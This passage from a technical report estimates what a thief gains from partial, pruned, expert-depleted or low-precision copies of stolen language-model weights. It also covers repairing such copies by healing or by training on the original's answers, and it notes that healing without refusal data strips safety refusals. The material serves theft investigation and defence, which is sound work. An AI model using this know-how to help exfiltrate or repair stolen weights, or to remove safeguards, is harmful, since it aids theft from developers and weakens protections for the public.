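Retention figures can also be too high. Healing the Llama model on one million tokens raised its ability to produce correctly structured data to 149 percent of the original level, because the training taught a format that the intact model had handled badly. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which an AI agent edited the weights of an undamaged model. The edits raised the model's score for matching reference solutions to second-order differential equations by 24 to 32 percent, but it solved no more of the equations correctly and had only learned to write its answers in the expected notation.

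Multiple-choice tests add another distortion, since a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this with

corrected retention = (s − c) / (s₀ − c)

where s is the damaged model's score, s₀ the intact model's and c the score from guessing. The pruned Llama 3.2 1B appeared to keep 76 percent of its knowledge score, but its corrected retention was −5 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The correction matters less for larger models with higher scores. Applied to the average scores behind Shrestha and colleagues' 91 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, it gives about 86 percent. That is still far above the 63 percent on generative tests, so guessing does not account for the gap between the two.

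Pruning can weaken a model's safeguards, which may suit the thief. The four intact models that Dhoka and colleagues tested refused 66 to 97 percent of unsafe requests, and the pruned versions refused 29 to 51 percent. Healing on examples of refusal could restore the safeguards, but a thief has no reason to use such examples. A version of Qwen healed without them refused 50 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 97 percent before pruning.

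### A thief does not choose the gap

Pruning researchers look for the layers whose loss does the least harm, but a thief gets whatever arrived before the transfer stopped. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which layers are missing. They grouped the layers of four models into pairs and tested every combination of up to six missing pairs (four in the largest model), about 53,000 damaged models in all.

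Each model had a few critical pairs, usually the first ones. Losing any one of them more than doubled the model's perplexity, and the best combinations always kept them. In Llama 3.1 8B, 3 of the 16 pairs were critical. If a thief lost four pairs at random, the chance that all three critical pairs survived would be

C(13, 4) / C(16, 4) = 715 / 1,820 ≈ 39%

Losing a random quarter of the layers would therefore hit at least one critical pair about 61 percent of the time, while a pruner would always avoid those pairs.

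The effect of missing pairs also depends on whether they are adjacent. Su and colleagues found that losing two neighboring pairs usually does more damage than the two separate losses added together. When four or more pairs were missing and the model simply skipped them, even the best unbroken gap gave a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher than the best scattered one. A copy that proceeds in order leaves an unbroken gap when interrupted, while a program that copies many files at once would leave scattered gaps. Yun and colleagues instead fit a linear map to replace the missing pairs. An unbroken gap is then close to the best choice, because one map can approximate the combined effect of a whole run of neighbors. But fitting the map requires the intact model, so the thief can't use this remedy.

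Healing, or further training after layers are removed, reduces the advantage of choosing those layers carefully. Su and colleagues gave some of their models 200 steps of further training, and the benefit of their selection method over an older one shrank. Gromov and colleagues compared removing a carefully chosen block of layers with a crude rule that removes the deepest layers first but keeps the last one. The crude rule did badly without healing but nearly matched the careful choice with it, even though each healing run used at most 328 million tokens and a single processor.

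Shrestha and colleagues also removed the last quarter of the layers, regardless of what those layers did, so their results allow a closer comparison. The next table gives retention on generative tests. The "chosen" layers are those whose output was most similar to their input. For healing, "public data" means published answers, and "own answers" means new answers that the intact model wrote to the same questions.

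| Model | Last quarter, public data | Last quarter, own answers | Chosen layers, public data | Chosen layers, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 36.6% | 32.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 47.9% | 22.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.8% | 32.7% | 28.5% | 45.5% |

With public data, choosing which layers were missing made little difference and sometimes hurt, and all six results were between 23 and 32 percent. The often-quoted 63 percent for Llama required both a choice of missing layers and the intact model's answers, and a thief starts with neither. The model missing its last quarter kept 36.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for the model with chosen layers missing. Most of that difference comes from the news summary test, on which the first kept 3 percent and the second kept 75. On mathematics and programming alone, their averages were about 48 and 59 percent.

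A thief without the missing layers can often still buy the intact model's answers through the developer's paid service. Training new layers to match those answers is a different kind of repair from the healing in these experiments. If the stolen model was unreleased, the thief can't buy its answers, and the public-data columns are the better guide.

In other respects the experiments may make a thief's position look worse than it is. Pruners leave the gap empty because they want a smaller model, but a thief who wants the original abilities back and does not mind the size could replace the missing layers with new ones. Shrestha and colleagues also deliberately kept to small training budgets, and a state with a large cluster could train for thousands of times longer. They report what healing achieves with a small amount of training, and say they have not shown full recovery to be impossible.

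### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than any model worth a serious break-in. Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated pruning better. They suggest that a model with more layers can spare more of them, or that smaller models have less redundancy because they trained on more data relative to their size. If the trend holds for larger models, the small-model results underestimate how well a large stolen model would tolerate missing layers. Tolerance also varied by model family, as Llama-2 models kept their MMLU scores until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were gone, while the Qwen models' scores collapsed at 20 percent.

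Su and colleagues included one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers. When they removed 16 layers and filled each gap with a linear map, the loss depended heavily on which layers they removed. The intact model averaged 72.8 percent on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would average 35 percent. The best choice of layers to remove lowered the average to 66.8 percent, while another selection method, which removed this model's first layers, lowered it to 42.2 percent. Corrected for guessing, the two versions kept 84 percent and 19 percent of the intact model's score.

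For models with 70 billion parameters or more, the evidence comes mainly from NVIDIA, which has cut down large models to make them cheaper to run. Its *Puzzle* (2024) describes a method that replaces parts of each layer with smaller parts, trains each replacement to imitate the original, and searches for the combination that best balances accuracy and speed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut to 51 billion regained 98.8 percent of its original accuracy, on MMLU and a test of conversation, after training on only 3.7 billion tokens. A version cut to 49 billion reached 98.5 percent after 2.9 billion tokens and 99.6 percent after 8.7 billion. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) applies the method to Llama 3.1 405B and reports that removing attention and shrinking the feed-forward parts saved the most time and memory.

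The resulting model has 253 billion parameters. According to *FFN Fusion* (2025), 50 consecutive layers have no attention, only feed-forward weights. NVIDIA then merged runs of these layers into fewer, wider ones whose parts run in parallel, so each part no longer receives the output of the one that used to precede it. The model works after retraining, which suggests that neighboring layers in a very large model can be nearly independent. A gap would do little harm where that is true.

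These recoveries are much better than those of the small models, but the conditions were also much easier. NVIDIA removed parts of layers, tested each change before adopting it, and used the complete original both to train the replacements and as a teacher afterwards. Even then, some repairs took more effort. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes how NVIDIA reduced a model from 56 to 47 billion parameters by testing three candidates with about 7 billion tokens each and then training the best on another 63 billion. The best candidate depended on whether the goal was coding or common sense. The NVIDIA results are best read as what a model's owner can achieve. They include no comparable figure for a thief, since the largest model in these studies that was healed after losing whole layers was Llama-2-70B, from 2023. None of the studies removed whole layers from a model with hundreds of experts per layer,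 as most of today's largest models have.

### The last fifth and the first few

Suppose two thieves each copy only part of an 80-layer model. One lacks the last 16 layers and has about 80 percent of the weights. The other lacks the first four layers and has about 95 percent. The evidence suggests that the first theft is worse for the developer, even though that thief has less of the model.

The first thief can expect a model that runs badly until healed. In Gromov and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-70B, removing the deepest layers in order soon brought multiple-choice scores close to guessing, but with about a fifth of the layers gone, a small amount of healing restored the scores nearly to their original level. Those tests kept the final layer, which the thief does not have. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from the very end. After healing on public data, their three models in the table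 above kept 78 to 84 percent of their original scores on classification and about 30 percent on generative tests. Qwen did worse, keeping 67 and 26 percent even when healed on the intact model's own answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and the thief lacks a fifth, so the thief might do slightly better. If the missing files also held the output head, the thief would first have to train a new one.

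The second thief has the more fundamental problem, because every surviving layer learned to work on the output of the first layers, which combine neighboring tokens into something the rest of the model can use. Su and colleagues found that the critical layers were usually the first ones. Their linear map cannot be applied to a gap at the very start, because it modifies the last layer before the gap and there is none. Dhoka and colleagues never removed the first layer, and Shrestha and colleagues mostly excluded it from their single-layer tests because the results were so poor.

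Shrestha and colleagues found exceptions in Qwen2.5 7B, where removing some early layers had little effect, though removing another made the model repeat itself and sharply lowered its scores. A thief might also be able to train four new first layers fairly quickly while leaving the other 76 unchanged, because early layers may do simpler work than later ones. None of these studies tested that, so we don't know how much work the second thief would need to do to repair the model, while the first thief can at least get a partly working model with little effort.

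A thief who misses only one file of a model like Kimi K2.7 Code, where each file appears to hold one layer, would lack about one layer in 60. Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from models of 28 and 32 layers and still measured about 85 to 90 percent of the original performance. One layer in 60 is about a quarter of the proportion they removed. Unless the missing layer is the last or one of the first, investigators should probably treat such a theft as close to complete.

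The fragment is worth something to the first thief only if the healed model is better than what is available for free. Healing on the scale of these experiments costs very little compared with the original training. If the full run used 15 trillion tokens and cost $500 million, even training on 94 billion tokens, as NVIDIA did with its half-depth model, would cost roughly $3 million. But a model that has lost a third or more of its ability in mathematics and programming would almost certainly be worse at both than an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, so A and the worth of the fragment would both be close to zero. To beat the free model, the thief would have to recover nearly all of the original's ability. If that took 5 percent of the original training, the thief would need 750 billion tokens and $25 million, and by the earlier estimates the fragment would still be worth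 tens of millions of dollars to a thief who could afford the repair. However, 750 billion tokens is about eight times as many as the largest of these experiments on missing layers used, and the experiments do not show whether that would be enough.

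## Losses spread through every layer: slices, experts and numerical precision

When a stolen model is missing whole layers, the remaining layers still have their original weights. Other losses damage every layer. A thief without one processor's files may be missing a slice of every matrix, or some of the experts in every layer. A thief may also have every weight, but at lower numerical precision than the original. In these cases all the layers are present, but each one's output differs from the input the next layer was trained on.

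The damage depends on much more than the amount missing. In published experiments, one large model lost three quarters of its experts and kept 97 percent of its score on a mathematics test. Another lost 10 of its 15,677 experts and kept 4 percent of its score on the same test.

### A slice of every layer

Suppose a thief has the files of seven out of eight processors, and so lacks an eighth of the attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer. The output of a feed-forward part is a sum over its units:

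f(x) = Σ_j a_j(x) · w_j

Here a_j(x) is how strongly unit j responds to the input x, and w_j is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Attention adds up its heads' contributions in much the same way, so losing the slice removes an eighth of the terms from every sum. If the terms were independent and similar in size, the length of the missing part would be √(1/8), or about 35 percent, of the length of the full output vector. Losing 12.5 percent of the weights could therefore put each layer's output off by about a third, and later layers would receive the accumulated errors of the earlier ones.

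Healing, or further training after the cut, can repair a narrowed model under good conditions. It worked for NVIDIA's cut-down Llama models, but NVIDIA chose what to cut and used the intact model to train the smaller ones. A thief loses whatever the eighth processor held, so the fair comparison would be a model with parts removed at random, which NVIDIA's results do not include.

*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing just a few rows or columns from the matrices of LLaMA-2-13B badly damaged its command of language. Those rows and columns held the most important weights, so losing an average slice of the same size would do less harm. But a missing eighth is a much larger slice and could easily include some of those important rows or columns.

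Some models depend critically on single weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six weights to zero in each of five models, at positions that earlier research had identified. The table gives the perplexity and the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

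| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |

In five other models, setting the two largest weights to zero had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they picked those weights by size alone. The earlier research looked for weights that cause extreme values when the model runs, so the five models may have critical weights elsewhere.

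The critical weights are in the last matrix of the feed-forward part. The usual way of dividing that matrix puts each weight in exactly one slice, so a thief missing one slice in eight would lose Mistral's single critical weight one time in eight. If the critical weights fell into slices at random, the thief would lose at least one of Llama's three about 33 percent of the time, and at least one of Phi's six about 55 percent of the time. Two thieves with the same share of the same model could end up with very different copies, depending on which slices they took.

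Other critical weights are probably safe from this kind of loss. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting a single normalization weight in LLaMA2-13B to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Normalization weights take up so little space that the software usually gives every processor a full set, so a thief with seven files out of eight would still have that weight.

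It is unclear how hard it would be to replace a missing critical weight. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the most important weights of an intact model and froze the rest, the model's performance fell to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised OLMo 1B's score from 60.7 to 64.2 percent. A repair that adjusted only the damaged spot might fail in the same way, but none of these experiments began with a critical weight missing.

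Engineers who run large models do not try to work around a missing slice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, describe how Huawei's cloud service keeps DeepSeek V3 running when a processor fails. The first few layers of that model have an ordinary feed-forward network instead of experts, and Huawei splits it among four processors. If one of the four fails, the system stops using the whole group and sends the work to a complete copy elsewhere. (The same system can carry on without some of its experts.)

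A developer could also withhold a small part of every matrix on purpose. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, known as low-rank components, which can be ranked by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the strongest components, usually four per weight matrix, from models that run on phones and giving those components only to authorized users. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, four components amount to about 33,000 numbers, or 0.2 percent of the matrix. Removing them raised Llama 3's perplexity by 8,793 and the much older GPT-2's by 120.

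Ahn and colleagues tested repair only on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Withholding the components lowered its score for matching pictures to their descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118. Training on 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss in a single pass through the data, so a more determined thief might recover more. An interrupted copy would not lose these components, because ordinary files store matrices, or slices of them, in their original form. But if a developer keeps the components separately, a thief with 99.8 percent of the bytes would have to repair the model before it worked.

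### How a model runs without some of its experts

Losing experts is different from losing slices because the model never uses all of its experts at once. For each token x, the router gives every expert e a score a_e(x) and picks the K highest. The layer's output is a weighted average of what those experts compute:

y(x) = Σ p_e(x) · f_e(x), with p_e(x) = a_e(x) / Σ a_j(x)

Both sums run over the K chosen experts. If some experts are missing, the software can stop the router from choosing them. The router then picks the next-best experts instead, and the weights p_e still add up to one. Tokens that would not have used a missing expert pass through the layer as before.

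How often this happens depends on how many experts are missing. Kimi K2.7 Code uses eight of 384 experts for each token. If the router uses all experts equally often, a thief who lacks an eighth of them has about a one in three chance of having all eight experts a token needs in any given layer. For a thief who lacks one in 32, the chance is about 77 percent.

Hardware failures are fairly comparable to theft, since nobody chooses which experts a broken processor held. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 could lose one in 32 of its experts with little effect on accuracy. Huawei treats running without the lost experts as a practical alternative to reloading their weights, which would interrupt the service for longer.

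To balance the work of serving a model, Huawei's system keeps copies of some experts on several processors. It also gives each group of processors a full set of attention weights. An intruder who misses one machine may therefore still get all the model's weights, and one who reaches only a single machine may get all of the attention weights and a few experts.

### Chosen experts and random experts

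Engineers have removed far more than one expert in 32 to make models smaller. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, run the complete model on sample texts and give each expert j a score:

S_j = average of p_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖

The average covers only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so a rarely used expert can still score highly if it contributes a lot when called. The researchers then delete the lowest-scoring experts, without any further training. The table gives results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The second column of scores shows the share of real software faults that the model fixed.

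| Model and experts removed | Writing code | Fixing software | Using tools | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, intact | 63.1% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| Kimi K2, 25% removed | 64.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2, 50% removed | 62.4% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, intact | 63.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 25% removed | 62.4% | 54.0% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
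| Qwen3-Coder, 50% removed | 61.9% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Removing half the experts barely affected programming, but Kimi K2 became worse at using tools, especially in conversations with several steps, where its score fell from 35.5 to 16.4 percent. Models with missing layers showed the reverse pattern, as they could still answer multiple-choice questions but lost the ability to write out solutions.

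The likely reason is the choice of sample texts, known as calibration data. For the large models, these included programming tasks, software repairs and tool calls, so the method kept the experts that such work needs. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead, programming scores collapsed, and several of the smaller models no longer wrote coherent answers. A mixture of data gave results in between, so an expert that seems unnecessary for one kind of text may be essential for another.

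The method of ranking the experts also matters. When Lasby and colleagues removed the quarter of Kimi K2's experts that the model used least often, the reduced model fixed none of the software faults.

Thieves rarely get to choose which experts they get, so random removal is again the better guide. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) directly compared removing experts at random with choosing which to keep. For the chosen set, the researchers looked for the experts that together best reproduced each layer's original output, then adjusted the weights of those experts to make up for the missing ones. The "chosen" column gives the results after both steps.

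| Model and test | Experts kept | Chosen | Random | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 25% | 94.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 50% | 96.5% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, programming | 75% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 25% | 86.9% | 1.4% | 97.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 50% | 97.0% | 27.1% | 97.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, programming | 75% | 62.1% | 22.4% | 65.3% |
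| Mixtral 8x7B, school mathematics | 75% | 32.9% | 20.2% | 47.6% |

Qwen3-235B kept 97 percent of its performance in mathematics with a well-chosen quarter of its experts, but could not solve a single programming problem with a random three quarters. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues made a separate model for each subject, so the mathematics result doesn't show how that model would do at programming. They also used the complete model for both the choice of experts and the adjustment. A small sample was enough, 63 of the complete model's correct solutions in the case of Qwen3-235B, but a thief with only a quarter of the experts cannot record what the full layers would have computed.

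An intruder who can run the complete model before copying it may be able to choose the experts needed for a particular purpose. If the missing experts do not match the boundaries between files or processors, someone may have made such a choice, and investigators should then assume that the copy works well for at least one purpose.

In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed experts at random from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model with 128 experts per layer, and found that these losses did less harm.

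| Qwen3-30B | Intact | Random 25% lost | Random 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General multiple-choice tests, average | 77.3% | 68.6% | 48.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.4% | 64.5% | 30.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.0% | 79.8% | 13.6% |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The model kept about 83 percent of its general score, corrected for guessing, after losing a quarter of its experts, and 44 percent after losing half. Scores on the hardest problems fell first. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the experts overlap. In any one layer, the number of distinct ways the outputs varied was at most about 65 percent of the number of experts. Unlike careful selection, which can drop duplicates, random removal also loses experts that have no substitute.

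The two studies got different results for the same model. With half its experts removed at random, Qwen3-30B scored 13.6 percent on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' tests and zero in Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' tests. With a quarter removed, it scored 79.8 percent on MATH-500 in the first study but solved no programming problems in the second. Losing experts may affect mathematics and programming to different degrees. Luck in which experts were removed may also have played a part, because a few matter far more than the rest.

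### A few critical experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B are "super experts", located in three consecutive layers near the start. Removing all three lowered the model's average score on nine tests from 70.2 to 55.0 percent, and its score in school mathematics from 89.6 to 42.4 percent. Removing three other experts chosen at random made no difference.

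The effect was much stronger in DeepSeek-R1, a large model that works through problems step by step. It has ten super experts among 15,677.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Intact | Ten random experts removed | Ten super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.6% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| Difficult science questions | 71.5% | 72.6% | 5.1% |
| Programming | 63.4% | 62.4% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity | 3.33 | 3.35 | 5.18 |

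Super experts produce extremely large values for certain tokens, and these values stay in the residual stream through nearly all later layers. Attention heads then direct attention they don't need elsewhere to those tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Without the super experts, the sinks disappear and attention goes to the wrong places throughout the model. The perplexity of 5.18 alone would suggest only moderate damage.

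This could explain some of the disagreement about Qwen3-30B. All three super experts remain about 42 percent of the time if a random quarter of the experts is missing, and about 12 percent of the time if half are missing. An average over a few random draws therefore depends heavily on whether one of those draws kept all three.

A thief missing a random eighth of DeepSeek-R1's experts would have about a 74 percent chance of missing at least one of its ten super experts. If one in 32 experts were missing, the chance would be about 27 percent. That is low enough that luck may partly explain Huawei's good result with DeepSeek V3, which shares R1's architecture. Alternatively, the model may be able to cope without one super expert, since the collapse in the table followed the removal of all ten.

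The developer can check whether the stolen files include the super experts, so investigators do not have to rely on these odds. The developer still has the intact model and can find its super experts by running it on ordinary text, using a tool that Su, Li and colleagues published. They found the same super experts with every kind of text they tried, and both before and after the final stages of training. If the stolen files don't include them, the thief would have to train replacements. This might take little compute, because a single expert is a very small part of a large model, but the researchers did not try it in these studies.

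### Every weight in fewer bits

A transfer much smaller than the checkpoint may still contain the whole model. Developers often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, a practice called quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Information theory sets a limit on how accurate the result can be. For independent numbers that follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the average squared error D at b bits per number is at least

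D = σ² · 2^(−2b)

The next table applies this to a model of one trillion parameters. Real weights are not fully independent, so a clever method could do somewhat better than the limit, but simple rounding does worse.

| Bits per weight | Size of the model | Smallest error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | practically none |
| 8 | 1 TB | 0.002% |
| 4 | 500 GB | 0.4% |
| 2 | 250 GB | 6% |
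| 1 | 125 GB | 25% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 87% |

The best evidence on 8-bit and 4-bit copies is what developers do. Kimi K2.7 Code comes with its experts in 4 bits, so a 4-bit copy of it is the finished product. Lasby and colleagues ran all their tests of Kimi K2 on a 4-bit version and those of Qwen3-Coder on an 8-bit one. Both models did well at programming, but without full-precision scores for comparison, the tests don't measure how much performance rounding removed. When rating a theft, a copy at either precision should count as the complete model.

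The losses become noticeable below 4 bits. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how much a thief could shrink a model if willing to retrain it afterwards. They report a reduction of 16 to 100 times with "minimal trade-offs", based on scores from two small models, Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives both models' MMLU results, with retention corrected for guessing.

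| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction | MMLU | Intact | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 56.5% | 97% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 56.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 56.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 70.5% | 89% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 70.5% | 80% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | 70.5% | 52% |

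The 16-fold figure refers to the smaller model, which was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, closer to a 14-fold reduction. Retraining used one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training total. A model with random weights still performed at chance level after the same retraining, so the compressed weights held most of the knowledge.

The larger model did worse at similar precision, but it had only 50 million tokens of retraining. More retraining might have closed some of the gap.

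MMLU scores probably overstate how capable these copies are. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's perplexity on web text rose by about half, while its MMLU score barely changed. Brown and colleagues report no tests that required the compressed models to write a solution or a program, and those abilities recovered most slowly after layers were lost.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. It comes from Llama 3 70B, where Brown and colleagues measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. That difference stayed very small down to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, but they did not test what the compressed model could do. A model can have a small average error and still not work. Setting one particular weight of Mistral 7B to zero ruins the model but hardly changes the average. The size of the error also depends on the size of the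 weights, which tend to be smaller in larger models. If Llama's weights were close to independent, compressing them to 0.1 bits each would lose at least 87 percent of their variance. Compression of 100-fold may turn out to work for very large models, but for now investigators have good reason to worry about transfers an eighth the size of the model and little evidence about transfers a hundredth of its size.

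The idea of using partly recovered weights is older than today's large models. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used a hardware attack to recover some of the bits in the weights of image classifiers. They then trained substitute models consistent with those bits, using at most a tenth of the original training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the substitutes were more than 90 percent accurate.

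Rakin and colleagues also used the substitutes to attack the originals. Pictures altered with the help of a substitute lowered the original classifier's accuracy to 1 or 2 percent, about as low as an attack with full access to the weights did. Knowing only the most significant bit of the weights was enough. The classifiers were tiny by current standards, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about language models, but the results support treating even a crude copy as dangerous when the thief wants to attack the original.

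### A quarter of the bytes

Suppose a company with a trillion-parameter model learns from its logs that 500 GB left its network. The model takes up 2 TB in 16-bit form, so the thief has a quarter of the bytes, but that fraction doesn't measure how much of the model's value was stolen. The 500 GB could hold any of the following.

| Contents of the 500 GB | Closest evidence | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|
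| A quarter of the layers | A model that lost half its layers kept 49% of its mathematics score after 94 billion tokens of healing | At best a head start on training a new model |
| A quarter of the experts, at random | 0.7% to 1.4% of the score in mathematics | Nothing usable without major repair |
| A quarter of the experts, chosen for one subject | 89% to 97% of the score in that subject | A good model for that subject |
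| Every weight in 4 bits | Developers release models in this form | The complete model |

The expert rows slightly understate how many bytes the thief would need, because they leave out the attention weights and the other shared parts. These add very little in a model like Kimi K2.7 Code.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. That fits the first two rows but not the third, at least for a thief with a single purpose. The value of the chosen experts still depends on the thief's alternatives. A good mathematics model is fairly cheap to get by distillation. Experts chosen for hacking could be worth more, but none of these studies tested whether hacking skills survive in the same way.

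The 4-bit copy needs no repair, so it is worth the full cost of the thief's best alternative. In the earlier example, that was the $60 million cost of waiting three months. The random quarter of the experts would be worth nothing unless the thief could repair it for less than the alternative costs, and no one has published what such a repair would cost.

Investigators who know only the size of the transfer cannot rule out the last row. They can judge how likely it is by finding out whether a 4-bit copy existed anywhere the intruder could reach, and whether the intruder had enough access to the machines to make one.

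## Rebuilding the missing part from the original model's answers

If the developer sells access to the complete model, a thief who is missing some of the weights may still be able to build a working copy. The thief can collect the model's answers and train replacements for the missing weights until the repaired copy answers the same way. This method falls between retraining the damaged model on ordinary text (healing) and distilling the original into a new model without any stolen weights. How much the stolen part helps depends mostly on which part is missing and whether a related public model exists.

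The closest experiments test ways to protect models that run on customers' machines. Some customers, such as hospitals, cannot send their data to an outside service, so a developer has to install the model on their machines and risk that someone copies it. Many processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model there makes it about 50 times slower. Because of this slowdown, developers have tried protecting only a few layers. Researchers test such schemes by acting as a dishonest customer. They take the exposed weights, query the complete model, and try to rebuild the protected part. A thief with an incomplete checkpoint and an account at the paid service is in nearly the same position.

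### The end of the model and the beginning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, ran this test on language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Their attacker knew the structure of the missing layers but not their weights. The attacker set those weights to random numbers, then trained the whole model on the original's answers to 51,000 questions and instructions. Half were practice questions for MMLU, and half came from a general collection of instructions.

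The result depended on which end of the model the attacker lacked. The table shows scores for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers. In the last column, the attacker had no stolen weights and trained a model of the same shape starting from random weights.

| Llama2-70B | Intact | Last two layers missing | First two layers missing | Everything missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.1% | 63.6% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
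| Practical common sense (PIQA) | 80.7% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 73.5% | 52.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.2% | 27.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average retention, all tests | 100% | 75% | 22% | 23% |

When the attacker lacked only the last layer, the rebuilt model kept an average of 78 percent of the original's scores. The same pattern held for three smaller models, which kept 74 to 89 percent when the last layer was missing and 22 to 25 percent when the first one or two layers were missing.

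A retention of 22 percent is about what guessing would produce. Eight of the 17 scores in the average come from tests with two or four options per question. A model that guessed on those tests and got everything else wrong would average about 23 percent. The 78 layers the attacker had therefore brought no measurable benefit.

Scores varied widely around the 78 percent average. Without its last layer, the rebuilt model kept 97 percent of its MMLU score and 80 percent of its score in school mathematics, but only 59 percent in programming and 40 percent on a second set of factual questions. Healed models with missing layers had the same weakness. The MMLU figures are also inflated because the attacker trained on practice questions for that test. The rebuilt Llama2-7B reached 110 percent of the original's MMLU score.

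Collecting more answers helped when the last layer was missing but did little when the first layer was missing. Huang and colleagues raised the number of training examples for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000. Retention rose from 86.5 to 96.9 percent without the last layer, but only from 25.3 to 25.8 percent without the first, which is still the level of an attacker with no weights.

Software that splits checkpoints by size can leave a thief with part of a layer, and the results for that case were less clear-cut. In Llama2-7B, an attacker missing only one of the first layer's four attention matrices rebuilt a model with 85 percent retention. Retention was 56 percent without all four matrices and 29 percent without the whole layer. For these tests, retention was calculated by dividing one average score by another, so a worthless model would have about 31 percent. In Mistral 7B, losing about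 half the first layer was as bad as losing all of it.

The output head is probably the easiest part to replace. Huang and colleagues point to work by Carlini and colleagues from 2024 suggesting that the final weights of a language model can be recovered from its output scores alone. The head is a single matrix:

z = W h

where h is the vector leaving the last layer and z the list of scores. A thief who has every layer can compute h for any text, so only W is unknown, and the relation is linear. A service that returns text without scores reveals much less. The embedding table is at the opposite end, before the first layer, and the experiments on Llama and Mistral never removed it on its own.

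### The transition-layer argument

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why early layers are harder to rebuild. They consider a simplified transformer that has only attention:

φ(X) = X + A(X) · X

X has one row for each token, and A(X) is a matrix of attention weights in which every row adds up to one, so each layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens to every token. Averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and reduces their differences. The researchers calculate that the common part doubles in every layer, while the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is below one and depends on the size of the weights.

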